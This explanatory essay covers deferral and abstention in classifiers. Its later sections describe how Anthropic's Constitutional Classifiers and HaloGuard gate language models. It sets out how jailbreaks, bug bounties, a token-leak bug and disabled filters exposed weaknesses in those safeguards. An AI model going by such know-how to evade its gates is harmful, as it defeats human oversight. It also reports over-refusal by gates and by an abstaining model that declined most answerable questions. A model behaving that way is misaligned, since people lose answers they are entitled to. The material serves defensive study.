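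## A room classifier for blind users: new classes, merged classes and referral to a person

A stored correction fixes one answer and, at best, its rewordings. An image classifier that confuses two kinds of room repeats the mistake on thousands of different photos, so there is no single answer to store. Its operators can instead change its classes (the categories it chooses from) or have it refer doubtful photos to a person. Practitioners suggested several versions of these ideas when Balayn and colleagues at Delft University of Technology asked what they would do with a faulty room classifier.

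### The Delft interviews

The team interviewed 18 data scientists and engineers from 17 companies and public bodies for about an hour each. Four had built an image model only a few times, seven had up to four years' experience, and seven had more than that.

All 18 participants received the same fictional scenario. A company wants to help blind people understand the rooms they live in, and an intern has built a model that sorts photos into bathroom, bedroom, dining room, kitchen and living room. The intern fine-tuned a ResNet, a common type of image-recognition network, on pictures collected through Google searches. The internship has ended, and the participant has to decide whether the model is ready. Participants saw the model's accuracy, some example photos and a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the model gives each label to each kind of room.

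The researchers had planted faults in the material. The training pictures were sharp, professional shots of smart rooms, while blind users would photograph ordinary homes with simple cameras. Every living room in the training pictures had a television, and no other kind of room did. The model called only one of the example kitchens a dining room, and it was the only one with stools.

Participants disagreed about whether confusing kitchens with dining rooms was a fault. One would stop counting such a mistake as an error after working out why the model made it. Another would accept a wrong answer if the model gave 60% to "dining room" and 39% to "kitchen". A third pointed out that people and cultures differ in what they call a dining room. A fourth found 80% accuracy fine for a first version but wanted more than 95% before release, because blind people's safety depended on the model's accuracy.

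Participants who investigated the confusion mostly looked through the misclassified photos for objects that might have misled the model, such as a table in a kitchen. Only three tested their explanation directly, for example by covering parts of a picture to see whether the score changed. The others tended to make a correction, retrain and see whether the results improved. Because the model was hypothetical, the interviews show which remedies people thought of but not whether they would have worked.

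### Fixes outside the model

Most of the proposed corrections changed the training data, the training settings or the network's design. Balayn and colleagues put the rest under "changes in the model setup". Some participants would train a separate model for the classes the main one confused most, or split a class into several if its pictures varied too much. One would write a rule to override weak answers. For example, if the model gave "dining room" only about 60% and the photo showed metal and black glass, presumably an oven, the rule would change the answer to "kitchen". That participant said this was "not something that you should do" unless the project required it. Another would leave the extreme cases to human workers and let the model learn from their answers.

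The paper credits these ideas to participants with little computer-vision experience. One of them spoke of "hitting a wall" when it came to changing the network itself, which may be why they looked for fixes outside it. But the participant who suggested human workers had moderate experience, and the paper lists the participant who suggested the oven rule as inexperienced in one place and experienced in another.

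Balayn and colleagues also write that these remedies are useful in practice but not mentioned in the research literature. That is too strong for deferral to a person: *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) cites research on it going back to at least 2017. Balayn and colleagues also describe all the corrections as followed by retraining, but override rules and deferral to a person don't require it.

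### Which changes need training

The study's remedies do not include merging classes, though it is one of the easiest options. The table adds it and a few others.

| Change | Example | Training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Merge two classes | Always answer "kitchen or dining room" for either | None |
| Return a broader parent class | Answer "kitchen or dining room" only when unsure which | None |
| Add an override rule | Change a weak "dining room" to "kitchen" if there is an oven | None for the rule, but something has to detect the oven |
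| Add a model for the confused pair | A second model that has seen only kitchens and dining rooms | The second model |
| Split a varied class | "Galley kitchen" and "open-plan kitchen" | At least a new last layer |
| Add a class | "Hallway" | At least a new last layer |
| Add a class to a model that compares images with text | Type "a photo of a hallway" | None |

The last layer of a ResNet turns a numerical description of the photo into one score per class. In ResNet-50, a widely used version, the description has 2,048 numbers. Each class has one weight per number plus a constant, so to add "hallway" the team has to find 2,049 new values by training on labelled photos of hallways. The earlier layers can stay as they are, so this takes much less computation than retraining the whole network. Because the new class competes with the old ones, the model may now label some photos "hallway" that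 it used to label correctly, so the team has to test all the classes again.

Splitting a class takes the same kind of training, and someone also has to sort the existing kitchen photos into types. Users don't have to see the finer classes, because the app can add their scores and report "kitchen".

A model that compares images with text, such as OpenAI's CLIP, turns the photo into one list of numbers and each label into another, then chooses the label whose list is most similar to the photo's. Unlike the intern's ResNet, it has no fixed last layer of classes, so an operator can add a class by typing its name, provided the model learned in training what that kind of room looks like. The wording matters, since "hall" might match photos of concert halls.

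### Merged classes and parent classes

Suppose the room classifier gives a photo 0.46 for "kitchen", 0.41 for "dining room" and 0.13 for the other three rooms together. Neither of the top two scores is convincing, but the merged class "kitchen or dining room" gets 0.46 + 0.41 = 0.87. Adding the scores is valid because the classifier is designed on the assumption that each photo shows exactly one of five rooms. In an app that scores each label separately, an open-plan room might get 0.9 for each of the two labels, and the sum of 1.8 would be meaningless as a probability.

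Merging can also change which class scores highest. If "living room" scores 0.42, "kitchen" 0.30 and "dining room" 0.28, the model outputs "living room". After merging, it outputs "kitchen or dining room", which scores 0.58. If the photo shows a living room, the merged output is wrong where the original was right. The operators can prevent this by choosing the highest-scoring of the original five classes first, then changing "kitchen" or "dining room" to the merged name.

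A second model for the confused pair would keep the two rooms as separate classes. The main model gives the pair a score of 0.87, and the second model divides that score between the two rooms. If the kitchen's share is 90%, its final score is 0.87 × 0.9, or about 0.78.

A permanent merger withholds the distinction even when the model is sure of it, as the captioner that called everyone a "healthcare professional" did. Deleting "dining room", as Google deleted "gorilla", would lose even more. A blind person may well want to know whether there is a hot stove nearby. The app can therefore keep all five classes and fall back on the parent class only when it needs to. With a threshold of 0.7 for any answer, three invented photos would come out like this:

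| Photo | Kitchen | Dining room | Both together | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oven and sink | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.97 | "Kitchen" |
| Table and stools | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.87 | "Kitchen or dining room" |
| Dark corner | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | None: a person looks at it |

Parent classes make accuracy look better than it is. An app that answered "a room" to everything would never be wrong, so the operators should count vague answers separately from exact ones.

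### How error falls as the model answers less

The photo of the dark corner goes to a person because no answer reaches the threshold. The share of cases that the model answers itself is its coverage. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and usually lowers the error rate among the remaining answers too. Take 1,000 invented photos and a model that is right about 80% of them:

| Lowest score the model may answer at | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Sent to a person | Of those, model was right |
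|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 200 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 140 | 15.6% | 100 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 60 | 8.6% | 300 | 160 |
| 0.9 | 50% | 20 | 4% | 500 | 320 |

Each step removes fewer errors per photo sent to reviewers. The first 100 photos contain 60 mistakes, but the last 200, between the 0.7 and 0.9 rows, contain 40. At 0.9 the reviewers spend most of their time on photos the model classified correctly.

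The best threshold depends on what a mistake costs. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives a language model one point for a right answer, takes away *λ* points for a wrong one and gives nothing for declining. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering pays when

*p* − *λ* × (1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > *λ* ÷ (1 + *λ*)

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, the threshold is 0.5. If it loses twice as many, the threshold is 0.67, and if it loses nine times as many, 0.9. The paper applied this scoring to published results for models from 2024. With *λ* = 1, GPT-4o scored −22.6 because it answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% wrongly. Claude 3 Haiku answered only 5.1% correctly, but it declined three-quarters of the questions and scored −14.5. The formula is only a starting point for the room app, because declining is worth more than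 zero if a person then gives the right answer, and less if the user has to wait for it.

### Scores that mean what they say

The formula also assumes that the model's scores are calibrated, so that, for example, the model is right about 80% of the time on photos it scores at 0.8. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), language models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. If the room classifier is right on only 80% of the photos it scores at 0.95, one in five of those answers will pass a threshold of 0.9 and be wrong, when the operators expected fewer than one in ten.

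Operators can often correct inflated scores without retraining. In temperature scaling, they divide the raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, choosing the constant that best fits a set of labelled photos. They can also leave the scores as they are and raise the threshold until the error rate on labelled photos is acceptable. This works as long as wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones.

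How well the score separates right answers from wrong ones matters more. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared two ways of ranking a language model's answers by how likely they were to be right. One used surface features of the answers, and the other added a probe, a small model trained to use the main model's internal numbers. When the model answered only the 70% of questions with the highest-ranked answers, 88.4% of its answers were right with the simpler ranking and 92.6% with the probe, so adding the probe reduced errors without making the model decline more questions.

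For the room classifier, the labelled photos are a bigger problem. If the team calibrates on the intern's web pictures, the model's confidence scores may be too high for a dim snapshot of somebody's kitchen. A threshold also misses every mistake the model makes with high confidence. Only six of the 18 Delft participants were concerned about these mistakes.

### Rules that pick out error-prone cases

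Another approach ignores the model's confidence and looks for the kinds of input on which it tends to fail. Ackerman, Bendavid and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Generation of Attention Rules For Containment of Machine Learning Model Errors*, describe software that finds such groups in four steps:

1. It takes labelled cases and marks each of the model's answers as right or wrong.
2. For every combination of up to three features, it trains a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions, to predict where the wrong answers are.
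3. It keeps the groups that are large enough and have an error rate too high to be chance.
4. It combines groups, preferring those that add many new errors and few correct answers, until it reaches a limit such as 10% of all cases.

The operators can then send everything in those groups to a person, or return a fixed answer. The method needs features that software can measure, which for photos might be brightness, contrast or size. A rule for the room app might pick out dark photos that the model labels as dining rooms. Operators could also reject dark photos before they reach the model, as an eye-screening system in Thailand did with unclear images.

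In the paper's toy example, a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. With a limit of 5%, the rules select 37 cases, including 13 of the errors. With a limit of 10%, they select 99 cases, including 21 of the errors. The larger selection contains 42% of the errors, about four times as many as a random tenth would. The error rate among the remaining 901 cases is 3.2%, compared with 5% for all 1,000.

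Ackerman and colleagues tested their rules on four public datasets, including census records and credit card defaults. On three of the four, the rules beat a confidence threshold on a combined score for errors caught, consistency and performance on new data. But most of that score came from the data the software had used to choose the rules. On new data the advantage shrank, probably because some rules fit chance patterns in the first sample. The researchers also did not test what happens after a case reaches a person. A team using such rules should check them on new cases before relying on them, and may want to combine them with a threshold, since each can catch errors that the other misses.

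### Language models that decline to answer

A language model can defer without a separate score by saying that it doesn't know, but getting it to say so at the right times is harder. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that had no definite answer, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose depends on a weight that the question leaves out. Larger models were hardly better at declining. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less often, on average, than the versions without it. A carefully written system prompt helped but did not solve the problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) partly blames standard tests, most of which reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

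Some newer models decline to answer far more readily, perhaps too readily. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 1,800 multiple-choice questions about financial facts from January to September 2026, many of which were probably too recent for the models to know. In one round the models had to choose one of four answers, and in the other they could also reply "I don't know" but were told to do so only if they lacked the information.

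| Model | Right when forced to answer | Coverage when allowed to decline | Right among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8% | 3.6% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | 12.6% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 37.5% | 15.4% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.6% | 17.1% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38.0% | 36.3% | 52.2% |

When allowed to decline, GPT-6 Astra answered about 36 of every 1,000 questions and got 35 right. It got 538 right when it was forced to answer. Guessing explains some of the difference, but pure guessing would get only 250 right. The model evidently declined many questions it could have answered, and in a product each of those would have gone to a person or received no answer.

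A model that declines often doesn't necessarily decline on the right questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Each question was asked twice, once with the right answer among the options and once with a wrong answer in its place, and the models could always decline. With the right answer available, they declined between 0% and 63% of the time, depending on the model. Removing it raised the rate by only about five percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically clear for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. Language models wrote and checked the questions without review by Arctic scientists, so some may be faulty. Even so, an operator should measure how a model's refusals differ between questions it can and cannot answer before using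 those refusals to decide which questions to refer to a person.

### How well people handle the cases they receive

Deferral helps only if people make fewer mistakes on the deferred cases than the model would. In the invented room example, a threshold of 0.9 sends 500 photos to reviewers and leaves the model with 20 mistakes on the rest. If the reviewers get 90% right, they make 50 mistakes, and the total falls from 200 without reviewers to 70. If they get only 60% right, they make 200 mistakes, and the total rises to 220. Reviewers may well do badly, because the deferred photos are the hard ones.

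The mix of cases can make them worse. Pesenti and colleagues first showed that models tend to defer the classes that were least common in their training data. In one collection of chest X-rays, the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images. Three deferral methods, each set to pass on about a tenth of all cases, passed on between 38% and 48% of the images in that class.

They then asked 226 people, recruited online, to sort 150 deferred pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Some participants got an even mix, and others got nine pictures of one kind for every one of the other. People recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies when the mix was even, 62% when smooth galaxies were the majority, and 79% when they were the minority. Non-smooth galaxies showed the same pattern.

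This is the reverse of a known problem in airport screening, where staff overlook dangerous objects because they rarely see them. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that their participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a run of identical answers. In the uneven groups, people who changed their answer after a long run were more often wrong, which fits that explanation but does not prove it. The participants were not experts and got no feedback on their answers, so trained reviewers who get feedback might do better.

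If the room classifier mostly refers photos of kitchens to reviewers, they could start labeling some of them dining rooms for the sake of variety. Pesenti and colleagues propose warning reviewers that the mix may be uneven, but they have not tested this. The operators could also add photos of other rooms whose correct labels are known. This would balance the mix and show how accurate the reviewers are, but it would also give them more photos to check.

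Reviewers may also get tired. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) proposes a system that tracks how many cases a reviewer has handled and gives work back to the model when the reviewer is tired. The paper relies on simulated reviewers whose accuracy rises with practice and then falls. The people sorting galaxies showed no such decline, but they looked at only 150 pictures, far fewer than someone who reviews photos for a living.

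## Constitutional Classifiers: how a gate in front of a language model is built and tuned

People can review a few hundred doubtful photos a day, but a popular chatbot handles millions of exchanges, and its users expect an answer within seconds. Operators of language models therefore often use a classifier gate instead of human reviewers. One of the best-documented examples is Constitutional Classifiers, which the AI company Anthropic built for its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs far less computation. Most members of both teams worked at Anthropic, so the figures come largely from the company whose product they describe.

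The gates are meant only to stop Claude from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse such requests, but some users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer anyway. The researchers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, because someone without expertise would need reliable answers to many questions in a row to build such a weapon.

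In Sharma and colleagues' early experiments, training the main model on known jailbreaks did not reliably generalize to new settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code.

### A constitution as a source of training examples

The "constitution" is a list, in plain English, of what the gate should block and what it should let through. The published example covers chemical weapons only:

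| Part of the constitution | Typical entries | What the gate should do |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chemistry | Acquiring or producing the most tightly controlled chemicals | Block |
| Harmless chemistry | School experiments, common medicines, the chemistry of cooking | Let through |
| Harmful, but not chemistry | Counterfeiting money, insider trading | Let through |
| Harmless, and not chemistry | Gardening advice, a workout plan | Let through |

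The third row looks odd, but this gate guards against one kind of harm and leaves the others to Claude's own training.

The researchers turn the list into a classifier in five steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in, because a refusal with the label "harmful" would teach the classifier the wrong lesson.
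3. Software makes variants of each example, for instance by translating or rewording it.
4. The researchers add ordinary harmless exchanges.
5. They fine-tune a language model on the labelled examples until it can tell the two groups apart.

The examples of harmless content matter as much as the harmful ones. Adding them improved robustness against jailbreaks by more than 40%. They help because operators have to raise the threshold if the classifier gives school chemistry a high score, and more harmful requests then get through.

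The best classifiers were trained from models that had not yet had any safety training. Sharma and colleagues suggest that ordinary safety training interferes by teaching a model a broader idea of harm than the constitution's. For example, the model may treat every discussion of explosives as harmful, even though this constitution covers only chemical weapons.

### Stopping an answer partway through

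The first version used two classifiers. One read the request, and the other scored Claude's answer after every token, which is a word or part of a word. The score was an estimate, based on the text so far, of how likely the finished answer was to be harmful. If the score passed the threshold, the software ended the answer. ChatGPT's name filter also seems to have checked text as it appeared, but only for exact strings.

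A gate like this can act too late, after the user has read something harmful. Sharma and colleagues checked for this with 10,000 answers to attempted jailbreaks. The system blocked 96.7% of them, but in 117 cases the part a user would already have seen was harmful.

To set the two thresholds, the researchers first limited how much the gate could raise the false-positive rate. The limit was 0.5 percentage points on real multi-turn conversations and five points on a set of harmless requests that look harmful. They then tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits.

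An early prototype had much stricter settings. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 to outsiders who could get it to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gave. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could not have used it in a product. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty on the first generation did find one universal jailbreak.

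The improved version had a longer harmless list, more training data and new thresholds. In automated tests, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against Claude alone, and fewer than 5% did with the gate. The gate increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

That last figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. It also applies only to the chemical-weapons gate. The same methods produced a false positive rate of about 1.74% when used with the prototype's broader constitution.

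The average refusal rate over all traffic also does not show whose questions are refused. The gate wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder test. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the small ones had too little chemistry knowledge to distinguish advanced work from dangerous work.

### Judging the answer together with the request

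Further testing showed weaknesses in the first version, some of which arose because it checked requests and answers separately. The answer "Leave it for twenty minutes, then strain it" could be about tea or something dangerous, and only the request shows which.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier". It scores the request first, then keeps scoring the request and the partial answer together as Claude writes. They did not need a new training method, because the existing request classifier worked well when it also received the answer.

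Paid testers attacked each design. They found 13 "high-risk vulnerabilities" in 695,000 queries to the old design and two in 226,000 queries to the new one. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run, because a larger model had to read Claude's answers as well as the requests.

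### A cheap first stage and a costly second one

Most exchanges have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes most of the computation. In the next design, a smaller classifier screened every exchange and passed only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The first stage could produce many false positives because flagged exchanges were checked again rather than refused immediately.

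The average cost per exchange is

*cost of the first stage* + *share passed on* × *cost of the second stage*

In Cunningham and colleagues' system, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the first stage costs 1 unit per exchange and the second costs 3, then 1,000 exchanges cost:

| | Exchanges | Cost of each | Total | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
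| First stage | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 77% |
| Second stage | 100 | 3 | 300 | 23% |
| Both | | | 1,300 | 100% |
| Second stage alone, for comparison | 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | |

Two stages therefore use less than half as much compute as sending everything to the larger classifier. The two stages, newer models and more efficient software together reduced the system's compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier.

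The disadvantage is that the second stage cannot catch what the first stage misses. If the first stage catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the system catches 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their test data.

The table also shows that compute use would fall by only 23% even if the first stage passed nothing on. To save much more, the team needed a first stage that used less compute.

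### Linear probes

A linear probe is a very small classifier that works from the main model's activations, the lists of numbers inside its layers that GRACE also uses. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

*z* = *w* · *a* + *b*

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

Here *a* is the list of activations for the current token, *w* holds one weight for each activation, and *b* is a constant. The product *w* · *a* is the sum of each activation times its weight. A score *z* of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and higher scores give higher probabilities. Training sets *w* and *b* without changing Claude's own weights. The probe worked best when it used activations from every layer.

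A probe adds almost no computation, because Claude computes the activations anyway. Using Google's open Gemma models as an example, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a large model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate small language model would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

A score for a single token is unreliable, since one alarming word can appear in a harmless answer. The researchers therefore trained the probe on the average score of the latest 16 tokens:

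*average at token t* = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) ÷ 16

This invented example uses four tokens to keep the sums short:

| Answer | Scores of four tokens | Probability from the highest score | Average score | Probability from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A history lesson with one alarming word | −4, −4, 6, −4 | 0.998 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Harmful instructions | 1, 2, 3, 2 | 0.95 | 2 | 0.88 |

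With a threshold of 0.5, a gate that reacted to single tokens would stop both answers, while one that used the average would stop only the second. Averaging over too many tokens can make the gate miss a short harmful passage, because the harmless words around it lower the average. Of the window lengths the researchers tried, about 16 tokens worked best. In live use, they replaced this average with a running one that gives recent tokens more weight, so the software stores only one number between tokens.

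Another problem in training the probe was that each label applies to a complete exchange, but the probe has to classify unfinished ones. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless sentences, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would label the shared opening harmful in one case and harmless in the other, which would push the probe's output for it towards 0.5.

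The solution was to weight each token in training in proportion to *e* raised to the power of its average score. A token with an average of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with an average of −3. This penalizes the probe very little for giving the harmless opening a low score, but heavily for a confident false alarm.

The final system uses the probe as its first stage. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate exchange classifier scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two:

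*final score* = 0.55 × *probe's score* + 0.45 × *classifier's score*

For example, a pharmacist's question might score 3 on the probe and −5 on the classifier. The final score is 1.65 − 2.25 = −0.6, or a probability of about 0.35, so the answer continues. Adding the classifier helps because the probe alone flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did. The probe and the classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so together they caught more jailbreaks than either did alone, and more than a pair of separate classifiers did.

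The probe forwarded about 5.5% of traffic, so 1,000 exchanges take roughly 55 × 3 = 165 of the units used above instead of 1,300. This nearly eightfold reduction matches the one Cunningham and colleagues report. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, Google DeepMind also uses systems that start with a probe.

### How much better the new gate is

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, including their own rebuilt version of the original:

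| Design | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Relative cost | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

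The clearest improvement is in how much computation the gate adds. Anthropic reports roughly 1% extra for the final system when it guards Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the gate in the 2025 paper.

Most of the fall in refusals has some cause other than the new design. Anthropic reports a drop of 87%, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%, but the two gates had different constitutions and guarded different models. The rebuilt version of the original design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two designs before it, which Anthropic evidently accepted in exchange for using much less compute.

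The security results rest on small numbers of vulnerabilities. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. They would have found 1.7 in the same number of queries at the two-stage system's rate, so this difference could easily be luck. Better evidence of progress is that the three newer designs together had eight in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the old one. This comparison is also imperfect, because the researchers changed some of the questions and rewards between rounds.

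Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system, but experts outside the programme found some for the two-stage system with considerable effort. A bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreak is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it sounds.

### Why most flags are wrong when harm is rare

Even a very accurate gate that refuses only 0.05% of exchanges, or one in 2,000, mostly stops harmless ones, because almost nobody asks a chatbot for help with weapons.

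Suppose Claude handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and the gate catches 95% of those. If it also flags 0.05% of the other 9,999,900, it produces about 5,000 wrong flags. Its precision is 95 ÷ 5,095, or 1.9%. The table shows what happens at other false positive rates:

| Harmless exchanges flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 95 | 38,000 | 0.2% |
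| 0.05% | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.005% | 95 | 500 | 16% |

A gate's precision depends as much on how common harmful exchanges are as on the gate itself. If 10,000 of the 10 million exchanges were harmful, the gate in the middle row would make 9,500 correct flags and still about 5,000 wrong ones, for a precision of 66%. An operator therefore cannot work out a gate's precision from laboratory tests alone, and also needs to know how common harmful requests are, which is hard to measure.

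The gate can still be worth using despite its low precision, because it stops 95 attempts that could contribute to a catastrophe, although five thousand people lose an answer. But the low precision limits what the operator can do with a flag. If Anthropic banned every account that triggered this gate, about 98% of the flags behind those bans would be mistakes.

False positives also mostly affect people who work near the forbidden subjects, such as chemists and biologists. Anthropic lets some users use models without these classifiers restricting the output. This spares them the false positives, but Anthropic has to decide which users to trust.

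A less precise classifier can still be useful if it does not block anything. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation after answering. The method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 100,000 of every 10 million harmless conversations, far too many to refuse. But each rating includes a priority score for human review, so staff can start with the worst cases.

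### HaloGuard, an open gate in 46 languages

Anthropic has not released its classifiers, so other companies cannot install them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from Astroware AI, presents a gate that anyone can download. Like Anthropic's classifiers, it is trained on data generated from a constitution. The data cover 46 languages, and the gate comes in two sizes, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion weights. It checks only the request, so it cannot catch a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent.

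Its constitution is much broader than Anthropic's, with 2,940 subcategories ranging from fraud and self-harm to everyday topics such as gardening. For each harmful subcategory, the developers generated harmless requests on the same topic in similar words. A request for help committing arson might be paired with a question about how investigators recognise arson. This stops the classifier from relying on alarming words, since they appear in both harmful and harmless requests.

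The smaller model had a false positive rate of 4.3% and a false negative rate of 9.5% across seven public tests in English. It scored higher on average than the eight open gates in the comparison, including one with 27 billion weights. For the larger model, one table gives rates of 4.7% and 7.7%, while another gives 3.5% and 9.6%, so it is unclear which kind of error the extra size reduces.

The developers also reviewed a sample of the apparent errors and concluded that 77% of the false negatives were mistakes in the tests, such as labelling "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. Correcting for these lowers the smaller model's false negative rate to 3.1%. But they judged the cases against their own constitution, which favours their model.

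HaloGuard's false positive rate of 4.3% cannot be compared directly with the 0.05% for Anthropic's gate, because HaloGuard covers many more kinds of harm and its tests contain many borderline requests, whereas Anthropic measured ordinary traffic. A fair comparison would run both gates on the same requests with the same rules.

The results in other languages are much worse. In a multilingual test, the smaller model wrongly flagged 68.5% of safe requests in Indic languages, such as Hindi and Bengali, and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages, compared with 22.1% in English. The larger model still wrongly flagged more than half in both groups. A company that relied on the English figures could refuse most requests from its customers in India.

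The training data partly explains this. In an early version, the developers had translated only the harmful examples, and the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Translating harmless examples as well reduced the problem but did not remove it, and the developers think the worst-affected languages need more and better examples.

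### Keeping a gate up to date

A gate is usually quicker to change than the model behind it. If the gate keeps blocking questions about swimming-pool chemicals, its operators can add that category to the harmless list, generate examples, retrain the classifier and reset the threshold. Sharma and colleagues found in early experiments that repeating this process reduced false positives. The classifier has only one task, so the team does not have to check whether the update has made Claude worse at translation or programming. The classifier is also small enough to train quickly. HaloGuard's smaller model took eight hours on two graphics processors.

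According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (2026), Anthropic updated the biology gate on Claude Fable 5 in August 2026. The gate hands blocked requests to a weaker model, and the update reduced these handovers by 85% in Anthropic's own tests.

Each update still needs its own tests, because a change that lets more harmless questions through may let harmful ones through too. Human testing can take longer than the training. In October 2026, Anthropic compared an automated attack system with the people who had tried to break three generations of its biology gates between April and September. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 pairings of a question and a gate, and equalled it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty programmes had run for weeks or months. The automated system helps Anthropic check each new gate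 faster, but attackers may eventually build similar tools.

Replacing the main model also creates work. A separate classifier reads ordinary text, so a team can reuse it with a different model, although the team should repeat the tests. A probe, like GRACE's codebook, depends on the activations of one particular model, so the team has to train a new probe when that model changes.

The software around the classifier also needs testing. During the bounty programme on the early prototype, the researchers traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. A more basic failure is to leave the gate switched off. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on 133 million exchanges with contractors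 over 11 months. Measuring the classifier's accuracy would not have revealed that gap, so operators also need to check regularly that every route to the model passes through the gate.

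## Claude Fable 5: a gate that hands requests to a weaker model

Anthropic's earlier gates ended an answer when they fired. On 9 June 2026, the company released Claude Fable 5, a language model with gates that covered far more subjects. When these gates blocked a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. They also blocked many harmless questions, and Anthropic has revised them several times since.

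### One model in two versions

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Fable 5 has all the gates, and anyone can use it. Mythos 5 lacks some of them, and Anthropic at first offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software.

According to Anthropic, the launch version of Fable 5 sent a weaker model requests about cybersecurity, most requests about biology and chemistry, and suspected attempts at distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival.

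The biology gate covered much more than its predecessors, which had blocked only a narrow range of questions about weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure that blocking those questions was enough, because the new model could do real laboratory planning and well-resourced groups might want its help. In one test, the model was better than software built specifically for proteins at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Researchers use such viruses to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

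Anthropic chose to block almost all biology requests at first, because building a more precise gate would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

### What happens to a flagged request

What a person sees depends on how they reach the model, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 sets out:

| Route to Fable 5 | What happens when a gate fires | How the person finds out |
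|---|---|---|
| Claude's website and apps | Opus answers instead | A notice names the model that answered |
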